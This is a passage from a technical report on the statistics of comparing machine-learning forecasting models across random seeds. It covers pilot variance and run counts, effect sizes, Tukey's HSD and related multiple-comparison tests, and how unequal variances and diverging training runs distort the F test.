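| 5 runs of one model | 4 | 0.030 to 0.14 |
| 10 runs of one model | 9 | 0.034 to 0.091 |
| 3 runs of each of four models | 8 | 0.034 to 0.096 |

The number of runs needed is roughly proportional to the variance, so if the true variance is at the upper end of the first interval, the experiment would need about 40 times as many runs as calculated from the pilot. A pilot is also more likely to underestimate the variance than to overestimate it, which leads to too few runs, because the distribution of a sample variance has a long right tail. With three runs of one model, the estimate falls below the true variance 63 per cent of the time.

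*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows how a small pilot can lead researchers to plan too few runs in reinforcement learning, where they often used five seeds or fewer. In one example, a calculation using the correct standard deviation gives 17 runs per algorithm. With a standard deviation 40 per cent too low, which the paper considers a plausible error for a pilot of five runs, the same calculation gives only 7. The paper recommends at least 20 runs in the pilot.

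Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, tested the whole procedure on a public collection of 1,000 trainings of one small image classifier. Their tests were meant to show that two methods perform equally well within a chosen margin, but such tests depend on the pilot variance in the same way. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, used it to estimate how many runs would give 80 per cent power, and then drew fresh runs for the test. About two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, and the tests achieved 66 per cent power with the wider of two margins and 60 per cent with the narrower. Part of the shortfall came from rare bad runs, which small pilots often miss. With five runs for each of two methods, a pilot has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of the worst 5 per cent of seeds.

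A common correction is to plan with an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate itself. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes the version proposed by Browne, who recommended the 80 per cent limit. With a pooled variance $s^2$ on $d$ degrees of freedom, the planning value is

$$s^2_{\text{upper}} = \frac{d}{\chi^2_{0.20,\,d}}\,s^2,$$

where $\chi^2_{0.20,d}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom falls below 20 per cent of the time. For a pilot with three runs of each of four models, this multiplies the variance by 1.74, and the requirement in the running example rises from seven runs per model to twelve. When Knopov and Shvai made this correction, power rose to 80 and 78 per cent. The price was an average of 50 and 121 runs in total, pilot included, compared with 34 and 77 without the correction.

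Pooling across models requires fewer runs of each model. As the table shows, three runs of each of four models estimate a shared run variance about as well as ten runs of one. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained 16 configurations of a small language model with two seeds each, added a few extra runs of one configuration, and pooled them into a variance estimate with 19 degrees of freedom. The resulting run standard deviation was 0.0036. An earlier estimate, made from the spread of the effects before any configuration had a second run, was about 0.020 because real differences between configurations inflated it. Pooling assumes that every configuration has the same run variance, and Sengupta warns that two seeds provide little information about any single configuration.

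That assumption can fail badly, even for one model on different data. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports that one forecaster's mean squared error on electrical transformer data had a standard deviation over five seeds of 0.001 when forecasting 192 steps ahead and 0.013 when forecasting 720. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) measures how much faulty sensors degrade forecasts. The range over three seeds was at most 0.118 for 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but 2.113 for the transformer model PatchTST on one air-quality dataset. A pilot is therefore a guide only to the dataset and horizon it used.

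For comparing two methods, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds and a calculation based on the smallest improvement that matters. Ten is a reasonable compromise, especially if the researcher plans with an upper limit for the variance.

### Unequal run counts

Researchers often run their own model more times than the baselines. Suppose the 40 runs in the example were split into 25 of A and five each of B, C and D, with the same means and standard deviations. The grand mean would move to 1.02, SSB would fall from 0.046 to 0.039, and F would fall from 6.13 to 5.2.

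Every pairwise comparison would also become less precise. The standard error of the difference between two models is $\sigma\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_2}$, so it depends most on the smaller run count. For two baselines, it would rise from 0.022 to 0.032. For A against a baseline, it would rise to 0.024, because A's extra runs don't make up for the baseline having only five.

Unequal run counts are sometimes a better use of a budget, however. *Optimal group sizes for testing group mean differences using the Bayes factor* notes that groups with a higher variance or a lower cost should be larger. For two models, a fixed budget gives the most precise comparison when each model's run count is proportional to $\sigma_i/\sqrt{c_i}$, where $c_i$ is the cost of one run. If the two models have equal scatter and one costs a quarter as much to train, the cheaper model should get twice as many runs. Equal counts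 are the sensible default when the costs and variances are similar or unknown. They also make the F test less sensitive to differences in variance between models.

### Effect size: eta squared and omega squared

Because F grows with $n$, enough runs will make any non-zero difference significant. If the gaps in the example were a tenth as large, with means of 1.000, 1.002, 1.005 and 1.009, about 430 runs per model would still produce a significant F. That many runs is a lot for training a neural network, but it can be practical for a small model or a cheap language-model query. The differences between models would account for about half a per cent of the variance in scores, and the best model's error would be less than 1 per cent lower than the worst model's.

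For this reason, a paper that reports F should also report an effect size. Eta squared is the between-model share of the total sum of squares:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{SSB}}{\text{SST}} = \frac{0.046}{0.136} \approx 0.34.$$

In the example, differences between model means account for 34 per cent of the variation among the 40 scores. This overstates the true share, because noise contributes to SSB. With four equally good models and three runs each, eta squared would average 0.27. Omega squared subtracts an estimate of the noise:

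$$\omega^2 = \frac{(k-1)(\text{MSB}-\text{MSW})}{\text{SST}+\text{MSW}} = \frac{3\times(0.01533-0.0025)}{0.136+0.0025} \approx 0.28.$$

According to *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, the difference between the two is typically small and decreases as the sample grows. In experiments with only a few runs it can be large, as the example shows when the means and standard deviations stay fixed:

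| Runs per model | F | $\eta^2$ | $\omega^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 6.13 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 61.3 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

F is 33 times as large in the last row as in the first, while both effect sizes settle near 0.315, which is $f^2/(1+f^2)$.

Both measures depend on which models are in the comparison. Replacing D with the very bad model from earlier raises eta squared from 0.34 to 0.95, with no change in A, B or C. The differences in the units of the loss are therefore also worth reporting, so that readers can judge whether they matter. D's mean RMSE is 0.09 higher than A's, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that pair alone runs from about 0.045 to 0.135.

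### Nine architectures and three seeds

*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, the study by Nabeel Ahmad Saidd mentioned at the start of the report, uses shares of variance to argue that three seeds are enough. It compares nine neural network architectures on 12 assets (four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four stock indices). Each model forecasts hourly prices 4 and 24 hours ahead, so there are 24 combinations of asset and horizon. Saidd used 270 runs to tune the models, then trained every architecture on every combination with the same three seeds. This took another 648 runs, for a total of 918.

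He divided the variation in RMSE into a part due to architecture, a part due to the seed and a residual:

| Scores included | Architecture | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw RMSE, all nine models | 99.90% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Normalised, all nine models | 48.32% | 0.04% | 51.64% |
| Normalised, without the LSTM | 68.33% | 0.02% | 31.66% |

Normalising rescales the scores within each combination of asset and horizon so that assets with high prices do not dominate. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, trained poorly on many of the assets, and its average errors were about 8 to 33 times those of the best model. Saidd himself calls the 99.90 per cent figure largely an artefact of that one model.

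The raw figure is also hard to reconcile with the published errors. At the 24-hour horizon, the LSTM had an RMSE of 10,879 on Bitcoin and 0.0036 on the euro-dollar rate. If the calculation pooled all 24 combinations, errors this uneven would put a large share of the variance into the residual, which is meant to capture how each model's performance varies between assets. A rough calculation from the published averages attributes only about a fifth of the variance to architecture, even after removing the differences in scale between assets. A figure near 99.9 per cent is more plausible as a share calculated within single assets.

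The architecture share therefore changes greatly with the scaling and the choice of models. The seed share is tiny in every version, but it measures only whether one seed number, such as 123, gives lower errors than another on average across all the architectures. There is little reason to expect this, since the same number produces unrelated starting weights in different networks. If a seed lowers one model's error and raises another's, the variation goes into the residual. Saidd concludes from the tiny seed share that three seeds suffice, but the share does not measure how much a model's error varies from run to run.

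*DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in 9,000 runs of image classifiers. The part of accuracy shared by runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.006. The residual, which included variation between reruns with identical seeds and settings, had a standard deviation of 0.021.

Saidd's results for single assets allow a better check because their residual contains only variation between runs. For the euro-dollar rate at the 4-hour horizon, architecture accounts for 97.44 per cent of the variance, the seed for 0.35 per cent and the residual for the remaining 2.21 per cent. A one-way ANOVA would count the seed and the residual together as within-model variation, for a total of 2.56 per cent, about seven times the seed share. Combined with the published mean errors, this total implies a pooled standard deviation across runs of about 0.00011.

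Three runs are enough to detect the largest differences on this series. TimesNet, the worst model, has a mean RMSE of 0.00298, against 0.00152 for ModernTCN, the best. But PatchTST is second with 0.00153, and its gap to ModernTCN is about a tenth of the pooled standard deviation. With three runs of each model, a t test needs a true gap of about three standard deviations to reach 80 per cent power.

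The pooled standard deviation may overstate the scatter of the two leaders, since Saidd reports that the more accurate models also varied less between seeds. Checking this requires the standard deviations of those two models, which can't be worked out from a variance share for all nine. ModernTCN has the lowest error in 18 of the 24 combinations, which is evidence in its favour, but of a kind that calls for the rank tests in a later section. Whether extra seeds would add evidence about new data is a separate question. On this one series, if the pooled standard deviation applies to both leaders, reliably detecting the difference of about 0.7 per cent in their RMSE would take at least several hundred runs of each.

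## Tukey's honest significant difference

The F test in the running example shows that the four models are not all equally good, but not which pairs differ. Tukey (1949), in *Comparing Individual Means in the Analysis of Variance*, wrote that such a result leaves the researcher "thoroughly unsatisfied". Researchers could look for these pairs by running a t test on each one, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Tukey's honest significant difference (HSD) test also compares every pair, but it limits the chance of even one false positive across all the comparisons to a level the researcher sets in advance.

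### Pairs and false positives

With $k$ models there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, because each model pairs with $k-1$ others and the product $k(k-1)$ counts each pair twice. Four models make 6 pairs, ten make 45 and twelve make 66.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of comparisons. Course notes from the University of Vermont credit the term to Tukey; older works often say "experimentwise". If all the true means were equal and the $m$ tests were independent, each at the 0.05 level, the rate would be $1-0.95^m$. That is 26 per cent for six tests and 90 per cent for 45, the number of pairs among ten means. *The GLM Procedure*, in the SAS statistics software manual, gives 90 per cent as an upper bound for ten means.

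The true rate is well below that bound because the pairwise tests share means. If A's ten runs happen to be lucky, A's mean is too low in its comparisons with B, C and D, so false positives tend to occur together. Six tests at the 0.05 level still produce 0.3 false positives per experiment on average, but these occur in fewer experiments than they would if the tests were independent.

| Models | Pairs | Rate if tests were independent | True rate |
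|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 20% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 61% |
| 12 | 66 | 97% | about 70% |
| 15 | 105 | 99.5% | about 78% |

The true rates for four and ten models assume ten runs of each and come from the studentized range distribution, explained below. The figure for twelve is from OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means*. The figure for fifteen is from Carmer and Walker's *Pairwise multiple comparisons of treatment means in agronomic research*, which assumes a field trial with four plots of each crop variety. Even the lower figures are far above 5 per cent. A researcher who runs uncorrected t tests on ten equally good forecasters will report a false difference more often than not.

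### The largest gap and the studentized range

Suppose a test compares the gap between each pair of sample means with the same threshold. If the largest gap, between the highest and lowest means, is below the threshold, so are all the others. When all the true means are equal, the test therefore produces a false positive exactly when the largest gap exceeds the threshold. Setting the threshold at the value that the largest gap exceeds in 5 per cent of such experiments holds the family-wise error rate at 5 per cent.

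That value depends on the noise in the runs, so the test divides the largest gap by the estimated standard error of one mean. The result is the studentized range:

$$q = \frac{\bar{y}_{\max}-\bar{y}_{\min}}{\sqrt{\text{MSW}/n}}.$$

Its distribution follows from the same assumptions as the F test. Take first the case in which the run variance is known and all the true means are equal. In units of the standard error, the $k$ sample means are then $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with density $\varphi$ and cumulative probability $\Phi$. Their range $R$ is at most $w$ with probability

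$$P(R \le w) = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(z)\left[\Phi(z+w)-\Phi(z)\right]^{k-1}dz.$$

The factor $k$ appears because any of the $k$ means can be the lowest. If the lowest lies at $z$, each of the other $k-1$ must lie between $z$ and $z+w$. The integral adds up the probability of this over all positions of the lowest mean.

MSW only estimates the variance, so the full distribution averages this probability over the possible values of MSW. The extra uncertainty raises the critical value. For four models at the 0.05 level, the critical value is 3.63 with a known variance, 3.81 with 36 within-model degrees of freedom, and 4.53 with 8. In R, `qtukey(0.95, 4, 36)` returns 3.81. The Nemenyi test, which a later section covers, uses the same distribution for average ranks.

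A t statistic divides the gap between two means by the standard error of their difference, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard error of one mean, so $q = \sqrt{2}\,|t|$ for a single pair. University of New Hampshire's *Topic 5* gives a way to check any table of critical values. With two groups and a known variance, $q$ should be 2.77, which is 1.96 times $\sqrt{2}$. The same conversion gives the familywise error rate of uncorrected t tests, which for four models with ten runs each is `1 - ptukey(sqrt(2)*qt(0.975, 36), 4, 36)`, or about 0.20.

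Omitting the factor of $\sqrt{2}$ makes the test much too strict. The SAS manual prints Tukey's criterion without it, as $|t| \ge q$. A reader who applied that formula by hand to the running example would use a threshold of 0.085 instead of 0.060.

### The test and its confidence intervals

Multiplying the critical value by the standard error of one mean turns it into a gap in the units of the loss:

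$$\text{HSD} = q(\alpha;\,k,\,N-k)\sqrt{\frac{\text{MSW}}{n}}.$$

In the running example, HSD is $3.81 \times \sqrt{0.0025/10}$, or about 0.060. Two models differ significantly if their sample means are at least that far apart.

| Pair | Gap in mean RMSE | $q$ for the pair | 95% simultaneous interval | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 0.02 | 1.26 | −0.040 to 0.080 | no |
| C − B | 0.03 | 1.90 | −0.030 to 0.090 | no |
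| D − C | 0.04 | 2.53 | −0.020 to 0.100 | no |
| C − A | 0.05 | 3.16 | −0.010 to 0.110 | no |
| D − B | 0.07 | 4.43 | 0.010 to 0.130 | yes |
| D − A | 0.09 | 5.69 | 0.030 to 0.150 | yes |

D is worse than A and B. The test finds no significant difference between C and any other model, so the models cannot be divided into non-overlapping groups. A later section covers such overlaps.

Each interval in the table is the observed gap plus or minus HSD. To see why they hold together, subtract from each sample mean its own true mean. What remains is noise, and its distribution does not depend on which models are better. The largest difference between these remainders is below HSD with probability $1-\alpha$, so

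$$P\Big(\big|(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y}_j)-(\mu_i-\mu_j)\big| \le \text{HSD for every pair}\Big) = 1-\alpha.$$

If someone repeated the whole experiment many times, all six intervals would contain their true differences in 95 per cent of the repetitions. Covering all six differences at once makes each interval wider than one calculated for a single pair. The interval calculated for D and A alone was 0.045 to 0.135.

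This argument holds whether or not all the models are equal. Suppose that D is worse and that A, B and C are equally good. A false positive among A, B and C would require an interval that excludes the true difference of zero, and the chance that at least one interval misses its true difference is at most 5 per cent. A test that protects against false positives only when every model is equal is much less useful, since forecasters rarely compare models that are all equally good.

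According to Benjamini and Braun (*John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons*, 2002), Tukey preferred intervals to tests alone wherever feasible. He later argued that two true means are never exactly equal, and that the useful question is whether the data show which is larger. By that standard, the result for A and B is "uncertain", because B could be worse by as much as 0.080 or better by as much as 0.040.

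HSD uses one pooled variance for all the models, which assumes that their variances are equal. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for multiple comparisons in One-Way ANOVA* describes an alternative without this assumption, the Games–Howell test. The next section covers that test.

### Tukey's 1949 paper and his 1953 manuscript

Tukey's 1949 paper, often cited as the source of HSD, describes a different procedure. The procedure first splits the ordered means wherever the gap between two neighbours exceeds the threshold of an ordinary t test. Within each group, it then checks for a "straggler", a mean unusually far from the group's average, and finally applies an F test to the remaining means. Tukey guessed that using the 5 per cent level at every stage would produce false positives in 6 to 8 per cent of experiments.

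The two procedures can give different results. In the running example, neighbouring means differ by at most 0.04, so the 1949 procedure makes no split at the first stage. It then separates D as a straggler and finds no evidence of differences among A, B and C. This result shows only that D is worse than at least some of the other three, whereas HSD identifies those as A and B.

HSD comes from *The Problem of Multiple Comparisons*, a long manuscript that Tukey finished in 1953 and never formally published. Benjamini and Braun report that he circulated copies on request. He claimed little originality for its components. *Type I Error Of Four Pairwise Mean Comparison Procedures* (Barnette and McLean, 2005) traces an earlier test that used the studentized range to Newman in 1939. Tukey's contribution was to build a general method around an error rate for the whole set of comparisons, with intervals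 as well as tests.

### Other thresholds on the same data

Several other methods also compare each gap with a multiple of the standard error of a difference, here 0.0224. They differ in the multiplier.

| Method | Multiplier | Threshold | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's least significant difference (LSD) | 2.03 | 0.045 | A–C, A–D, B–D |
| Tukey's HSD | 2.69 | 0.060 | A–D, B–D |
| Bonferroni | 2.79 | 0.062 | A–D, B–D |
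| Scheffé | 2.93 | 0.066 | A–D, B–D |

Fisher's LSD applies an ordinary t test with the pooled variance to every pair, without correcting for multiple comparisons. It has the lowest threshold and is the only one of the four to find a significant difference between A and C. The p-value for that pair is about 0.03 without correction and about 0.13 with Tukey's correction.

The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the six pairs needs a p-value of at most 0.0083. It works for any set of tests, however they depend on each other, but it has somewhat less power here than Tukey's method, which uses the exact dependence between pairs that share a mean. Scheffé's method allows for every possible contrast and so requires the largest difference between two means for significance.

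The University of New Hampshire notes show the same order in a real experiment on rice seedlings, with four treatments and five measurements of each. The thresholds were 0.124 for LSD, 0.168 for Tukey and 0.183 for Scheffé. Two of the acid treatments had means 0.14 apart, so only LSD found them significantly different.

Statistics packages also offer the Student–Newman–Keuls test, which uses a lower critical value for means that are closer together in the ordering. It controls the error rate when all the true means are equal, but can fail to do so when only some are. In an example from SAS, ten means form five widely separated pairs, with no difference within any pair. With large samples, the test amounts to five separate tests at the 0.05 level, so the chance of at least one false positive is 23 per cent.

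Carmer and Walker, two agronomists, argued in 1985 that pairwise tests don't need a correction and recommended plain LSD. In their example, a researcher compares 15 crop varieties by running a separate trial for each of the 105 pairs. With ordinary t tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.5 per cent, yet critics would judge each trial on its own. If the researcher puts all 15 varieties into one efficient trial, the chance falls to 78 per cent, but critics now object that it is too high. Carmer and Walker thought it wrong to penalize the better design. They also argued that missing a real difference can do more harm than a false positive, and cited an analysis of Illinois corn trials in which the best significance level was between 0.20 and 0.40.

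The argument is strong when each comparison informs a separate decision, such as whether a user should replace the model they already run. It is weaker for a paper that tests many models and reports the largest gap in its abstract, because the 5 per cent error rate of a single t test does not apply to a comparison selected for its size.

For large comparisons, a compromise is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Methods that do this are less strict than HSD when many models really differ. Benjamini and Braun report that Tukey himself adopted this approach in the 1990s when comparing educational results between all pairs of American states.

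### Planned pairs, one baseline, or the best model

HSD corrects for all $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, even if the researcher needs only some of them. If the researcher chooses those pairs before seeing the scores, a Bonferroni correction for them alone can be more powerful. In the running example, the Bonferroni threshold is lower than HSD's when the researcher tests no more than four of the six pairs.

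Holm's method has more power than Bonferroni's, with the same control of false positives. As Barnette and McLean describe it, the researcher tests the smallest p-value at $\alpha/m$, the next at $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first non-significant result. Of the six pairs in the example, A–D and B–D are significant. A–C has a p-value of 0.03, above its limit of 0.0125, so testing stops. Holm's method requires only valid p-values, so it also suits comparisons that do not share a pooled variance, but it does not yield simple simultaneous intervals like Tukey's.

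Researchers often only need to test whether any of several new models differs from an established baseline, which takes $k-1$ comparisons. Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, worked out critical values that account for the baseline mean shared by these comparisons. With four models and ten runs each, the threshold is about 0.055, compared with 0.060 for Tukey's test.

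One of Dunnett's examples has the same layout as a comparison of four models with three runs each. It compares the breaking strength of fabric from a standard process, which averaged 50 pounds, with that of fabric from three chemical processes, which averaged 61, 52 and 45 pounds. Dunnett's threshold is about 10.5 pounds, so the first chemical process, which is 11 pounds above the standard, is significantly stronger. Tukey's threshold would be 11.4 pounds, so the same difference would not be significant. Tukey's test would, however, find a significant difference between the strongest and weakest chemical processes, which Dunnett's method does not compare.

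A researcher who only wants to find the best model to deploy can use Jason Hsu's "multiple comparisons with the best". It rules out a model if its mean loss exceeds that of at least one rival by more than a one-sided version of Dunnett's threshold, about 0.048 in the running example. The method therefore rules out C, which is 0.05 worse than A, and D, which is 0.09 worse. B is only 0.02 worse, so A and B both remain candidates for the best model.

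Hsu's threshold can be lower because the only mistake it has to limit is ruling out the model that is truly best. That happens only if one of the best model's $k-1$ rivals beats it by a wide margin through luck, and the threshold limits the chance of this to 5 per cent. The method narrows the choice to A and B, whereas HSD could not separate A from C. However, its conclusion is more limited because it does not compare every pair.

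### More runs and more models

HSD shrinks as runs are added, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It shrinks faster at first because the critical value falls too. If the means and standard deviations in the example stayed the same, the results would be:

| Runs per model | Critical $q$ | HSD | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.53 | 0.131 | none |
| 5 | 4.05 | 0.090 | none |
| 10 | 3.81 | 0.060 | A–D, B–D |
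| 20 | 3.72 | 0.042 | A–C, A–D, B–D |
| 100 | 3.65 | 0.018 | all six |

With five runs, the unrounded HSD is 0.0905, so the gap of 0.09 between A and D is slightly too small to be significant. With three runs per model, a gap is significant only if it is more than two and a half times the run standard deviation.

An experiment planned so that HSD equals the smallest difference that matters is too small, because it will miss a true difference of that size about half the time. With ten runs per model, the true gap between two models must be about 0.08 for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. The correction for multiple comparisons reduces power somewhat. For a true gap of 0.09, a single planned t test has about 97 per cent power and Tukey's test has about 90 per cent.

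Adding models raises the threshold slowly. With ten runs of each model and the same scatter, HSD is 0.060 for four models, 0.073 for ten and 0.075 for twelve. Twelve models form eleven times as many pairs as four, but the threshold is only a quarter higher.

### Unequal run counts

When models have different numbers of runs, the standard error depends on the pair. The Tukey–Kramer method keeps the critical value and adjusts the standard error, so that models $i$ and $j$ differ significantly if

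$$|\bar{y}_i-\bar{y}_j| \ge q(\alpha;\,k,\,N-k)\sqrt{\frac{\text{MSW}}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{1}{n_j}\right)}.$$

If $n_i$ and $n_j$ are equal, this is the ordinary HSD. Otherwise, it replaces $n$ with the harmonic mean of the two run counts, which is closer to the smaller count.

With the earlier split of 40 runs into 25 of A and five each of B, C and D, the threshold is 0.066 for A against another model and 0.085 for any pair of the others. The fifteen extra runs of A have raised the threshold for every pair. Of the two differences that were significant, the one between A and D still is, but the 0.07 difference between B and D no longer is.

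Benjamini and Braun mistakenly describe the adjustment as using the ordinary average of the run counts, $(n_i+n_j)/2$. For A and C, this would give 15 runs instead of 8.3 and lower the threshold to 0.049, so their difference would be significant, which it is not under the correct formula.

Very unequal sample sizes can also produce odd-looking results. SAS describes four groups, A to D, in order of their means. A and D have two observations each, while B and C have 10,000 each. The small difference between B and C can be significant when the larger difference between A and D is not. Neither result is an error, because the means of B and C are estimated far more precisely.

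Tukey suggested the adjustment in the 1953 manuscript. He had no general proof, but wrote that it was "apparently in the conservative direction", meaning that the family-wise error rate would not exceed the chosen level. Kramer proposed a similar adjustment in *Biometrics* in 1956 without knowing of Tukey's. He illustrated it with Duncan's multiple range test, a relative of Student–Newman–Keuls, and noted that it also applied to Tukey's test.

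The missing proof affected practice for decades. Benjamini and Braun recount that an influential 1966 textbook recommended Scheffé's wider intervals over the method. Mathematicians proved the conjecture that the method is conservative for three groups in 1956 and for up to five in 1979. Hayter (1984) proved it for any number of groups and any run counts in *Proof of the Conjecture that the Tukey-Kramer Multiple Comparisons Procedure is Conservative*. The proof allows unequal run counts, but the method still assumes independence, normal errors and equal variances.

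### Whether F must be significant first

Tukey's HSD holds the family-wise error rate at 5 per cent without a preliminary F-test, and its derivation does not use F. Many textbooks still tell researchers to run it only after a significant F. This extra requirement can only remove findings, so it lowers both the error rate and the power.

Barnette and McLean used simulation to measure how also requiring a significant F affects HSD's error rate. They simulated normal data with equal true means for 42 combinations of 3 to 10 groups and 5 to 100 observations per group, with more than 180,000 experiments per combination at the 0.05 level. On average, HSD alone produced at least one false positive in 4.99 per cent of experiments, compared with 3.87 per cent when a significant F was also required. Adding the condition therefore makes the test stricter than the 0.05 level suggests.

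Testing F first makes more sense for Fisher's LSD, which has no built-in correction for multiple comparisons. If all the true means are equal, only 5 per cent of experiments pass the F test and go on to pairwise tests. This "protected" LSD controls the family-wise error rate for three models but can fail for more, because one very bad model can make F significant even if the others are equal, and those others are then compared using uncorrected t tests.

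Hayter (1986) calculated the worst-case error rate of protected LSD. With six models, it is about 29 per cent, which occurs when five have equal means and the sixth is far away. With four models, it is about 12 per cent. This situation is common in forecasting papers, which often include a weak baseline alongside several close competitors.

The Fisher–Hayter test, described on the CBU statistics Wiki, does require a significant F. It then applies HSD with the critical value for $k-1$ models. In the running example, this lowers the threshold from 0.060 to 0.055, which increases power slightly but does not change which pairs are significant.

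### When F and HSD disagree

The two tests respond to different patterns. HSD looks only at the two extreme means, while F uses the distance of every mean from the grand mean. For a given studentized range $q$ and an even number of models, F can lie anywhere between two limits:

$$\frac{q^2}{2(k-1)} \le F \le \frac{k\,q^2}{4(k-1)}.$$

For a given range of model means, F is smallest when one model is at each extreme and all the others are exactly halfway between, and largest when half the models are at each extreme. For four models with ten runs each, a studentized range that just reaches the critical value of 3.81 is compatible with any F from 2.4 to 4.8. The critical value of F is 2.87, so the F-test may or may not be significant.

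In the twelve-model table from the previous section, F was not significant. That table is close to the lower limit because its eight added models all lie in the middle. The gap of 0.09 between A and D exceeds the HSD of about 0.075, so Tukey's test finds a significant difference between them. A researcher who ran Tukey's test only after a significant F would have missed it.

The opposite occurs when A and B both average 1.00 and C and D both average 1.05. F is then 3.33, which is significant and equal to the upper limit. The largest gap is 0.05, below the HSD of 0.060, so no pair differs significantly. The significant F comes from the contrast between the two better models and the two worse ones, which Scheffé's method detected earlier.

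The F test and HSD can disagree without anyone having made a mistake, because each has a 5 per cent error rate when all the models are equal and each is better at finding certain patterns of difference. A researcher who wants to know which models differ can use HSD without running F first, and one who cares about groups of models can use F with Scheffé's contrasts. The researcher has to choose before seeing the results, because running both tests and reporting whichever is significant raises the error rate. In simulations by Barnette and McLean, both tests gave a false positive together in 3.87 per cent of experiments. If each test gives one in 5 per cent of experiments, at least one of them does so in about 6 per cent.

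## Unequal variances, skewed errors and failed runs

The F test and Tukey's HSD both compare the differences between models with MSW, a single variance pooled from all the models, so they assume that every model has the same variance. Their critical values also assume normally distributed errors. Forecasting runs often violate both assumptions.

Some architectures vary far more between runs than others. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tuned five leading long-horizon forecasting models and trained each with three seeds on 14 datasets. On weather data with a 96-step horizon, the linear model DLinear had a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.1678 both on average and in its best run. TimeMixer, a neural network, averaged 0.1567 and reached 0.1487 in its best run. These figures imply that TimeMixer's standard deviation was at least roughly 40 times DLinear's, so its variance was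 more than a thousand times as large. Baczek and colleagues trained two networks 256 times on electricity data, and the networks' variances differed by a factor of about 59.

The errors are also skewed. A loss can't fall below zero, and noise in the series usually keeps it well above that, so a lucky run is only slightly better than a typical one. A bad run can be much worse, because training can settle on a poor solution or diverge, meaning that the weights grow until the forecasts are useless.

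### A deterministic model among neural ones

Many classical forecasting methods give exactly the same score every time. Suppose D in the running example is such a method, with an RMSE of 1.09, and the researcher enters that score ten times to fill the table. D's variance is zero, so MSW falls from 0.0025 to

$$\text{MSW} = \frac{3 \times 0.0025 + 0}{4} = 0.001875,$$

and HSD falls from 0.060 to 0.052. The three neural models are as noisy as before, but a gap of 0.055 between two of them would now count as significant. If all three were equally good, the test would find a difference among them in about 7 per cent of experiments.

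For comparisons with D, the threshold of 0.052 is instead too strict, because only one of the two means is uncertain. The ten copies also add nine degrees of freedom to MSW without adding any information.

It is better to test the neural models among themselves and compare each one with D's score as a fixed number $c$:

$$t = \frac{\bar{y}_i - c}{s_i/\sqrt{n}}.$$

For C, this gives $t = -2.53$ on 9 degrees of freedom ($p = 0.03$). After Holm's correction for the three comparisons with D, all three neural models are significantly better than D. With the pooled HSD, the difference between C and D would not have been significant.

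### One diverging run

On the Exchange dataset of currency rates, Brigato and colleagues report a mean MSE of 33,705 for TimeMixer and a best MSE of 1.40. Both are averages over four horizons, but the failure occurred only at 336 steps, where the mean of the three runs was 134,815 and the best run scored 1.58. At least one run must therefore have had an MSE above 200,000. The other four models averaged between 0.89 and 2.21.

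It might seem that such a bad average would make the F test reject easily. In fact, a single diverging run pushes F towards 1. Suppose that one run of one model scores $M$, and that $M$ grows while all the other scores stay fixed. Terms in $M^2$ soon swamp everything else. The failed model's mean is about $M/n$ and the grand mean about $M/N$, so

$$\text{SSW} \approx \left(M-\frac{M}{n}\right)^2 + (n-1)\left(\frac{M}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{n-1}{n}M^2, \qquad \text{SSB} \approx \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)M^2 = \frac{k-1}{N}M^2.$$

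Dividing by the degrees of freedom, $k(n-1)$ and $k-1$, gives

$$\text{MSW} \approx \frac{M^2}{N}, \qquad \text{MSB} \approx \frac{M^2}{N}, \qquad F \to 1.$$

The limit is exactly 1 whatever the other runs show. In the running example, suppose one of D's runs would normally have scored 1.09 but goes wrong:

| Score of the bad run | D's mean RMSE | MSB | MSW | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (no failure) | 1.09 | 0.015 | 0.0025 | 6.13 |
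| 1.59 | 1.14 | 0.038 | 0.0088 | 4.37 |
| 2.09 | 1.19 | 0.074 | 0.0275 | 2.68 |
| 11.09 | 2.09 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 1.14 |
| 101.09 | 11.09 | 253 | 250 | 1.01 |

D's average gets steadily worse, but by the third row F is no longer significant. Tukey's test also misses the difference, because the studentized range tends to $\sqrt{k}$, which is 2 for four models and well below the critical value of 3.81. The inflated MSW also hides any differences among A, B and C. If only one of TimeMixer's three runs diverged at 336 steps, an F test on the five models would give a p-value of about 0.45, even though TimeMixer's mean error was more than 60,000 times that of any rival.

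With unequal run counts the limit is different. If the failed model has $n_f$ runs,

$$F \to \frac{(N-n_f)(N-k)}{N(k-1)(n_f-1)}.$$

With 28 runs of A and four each of B, C and D, F approaches 3.6, which is significant, if one run of B diverges, but 0.13 if the run is A's instead. Both limits depend only on the run counts and on which model failed.

### Dropping, capping and counting failures

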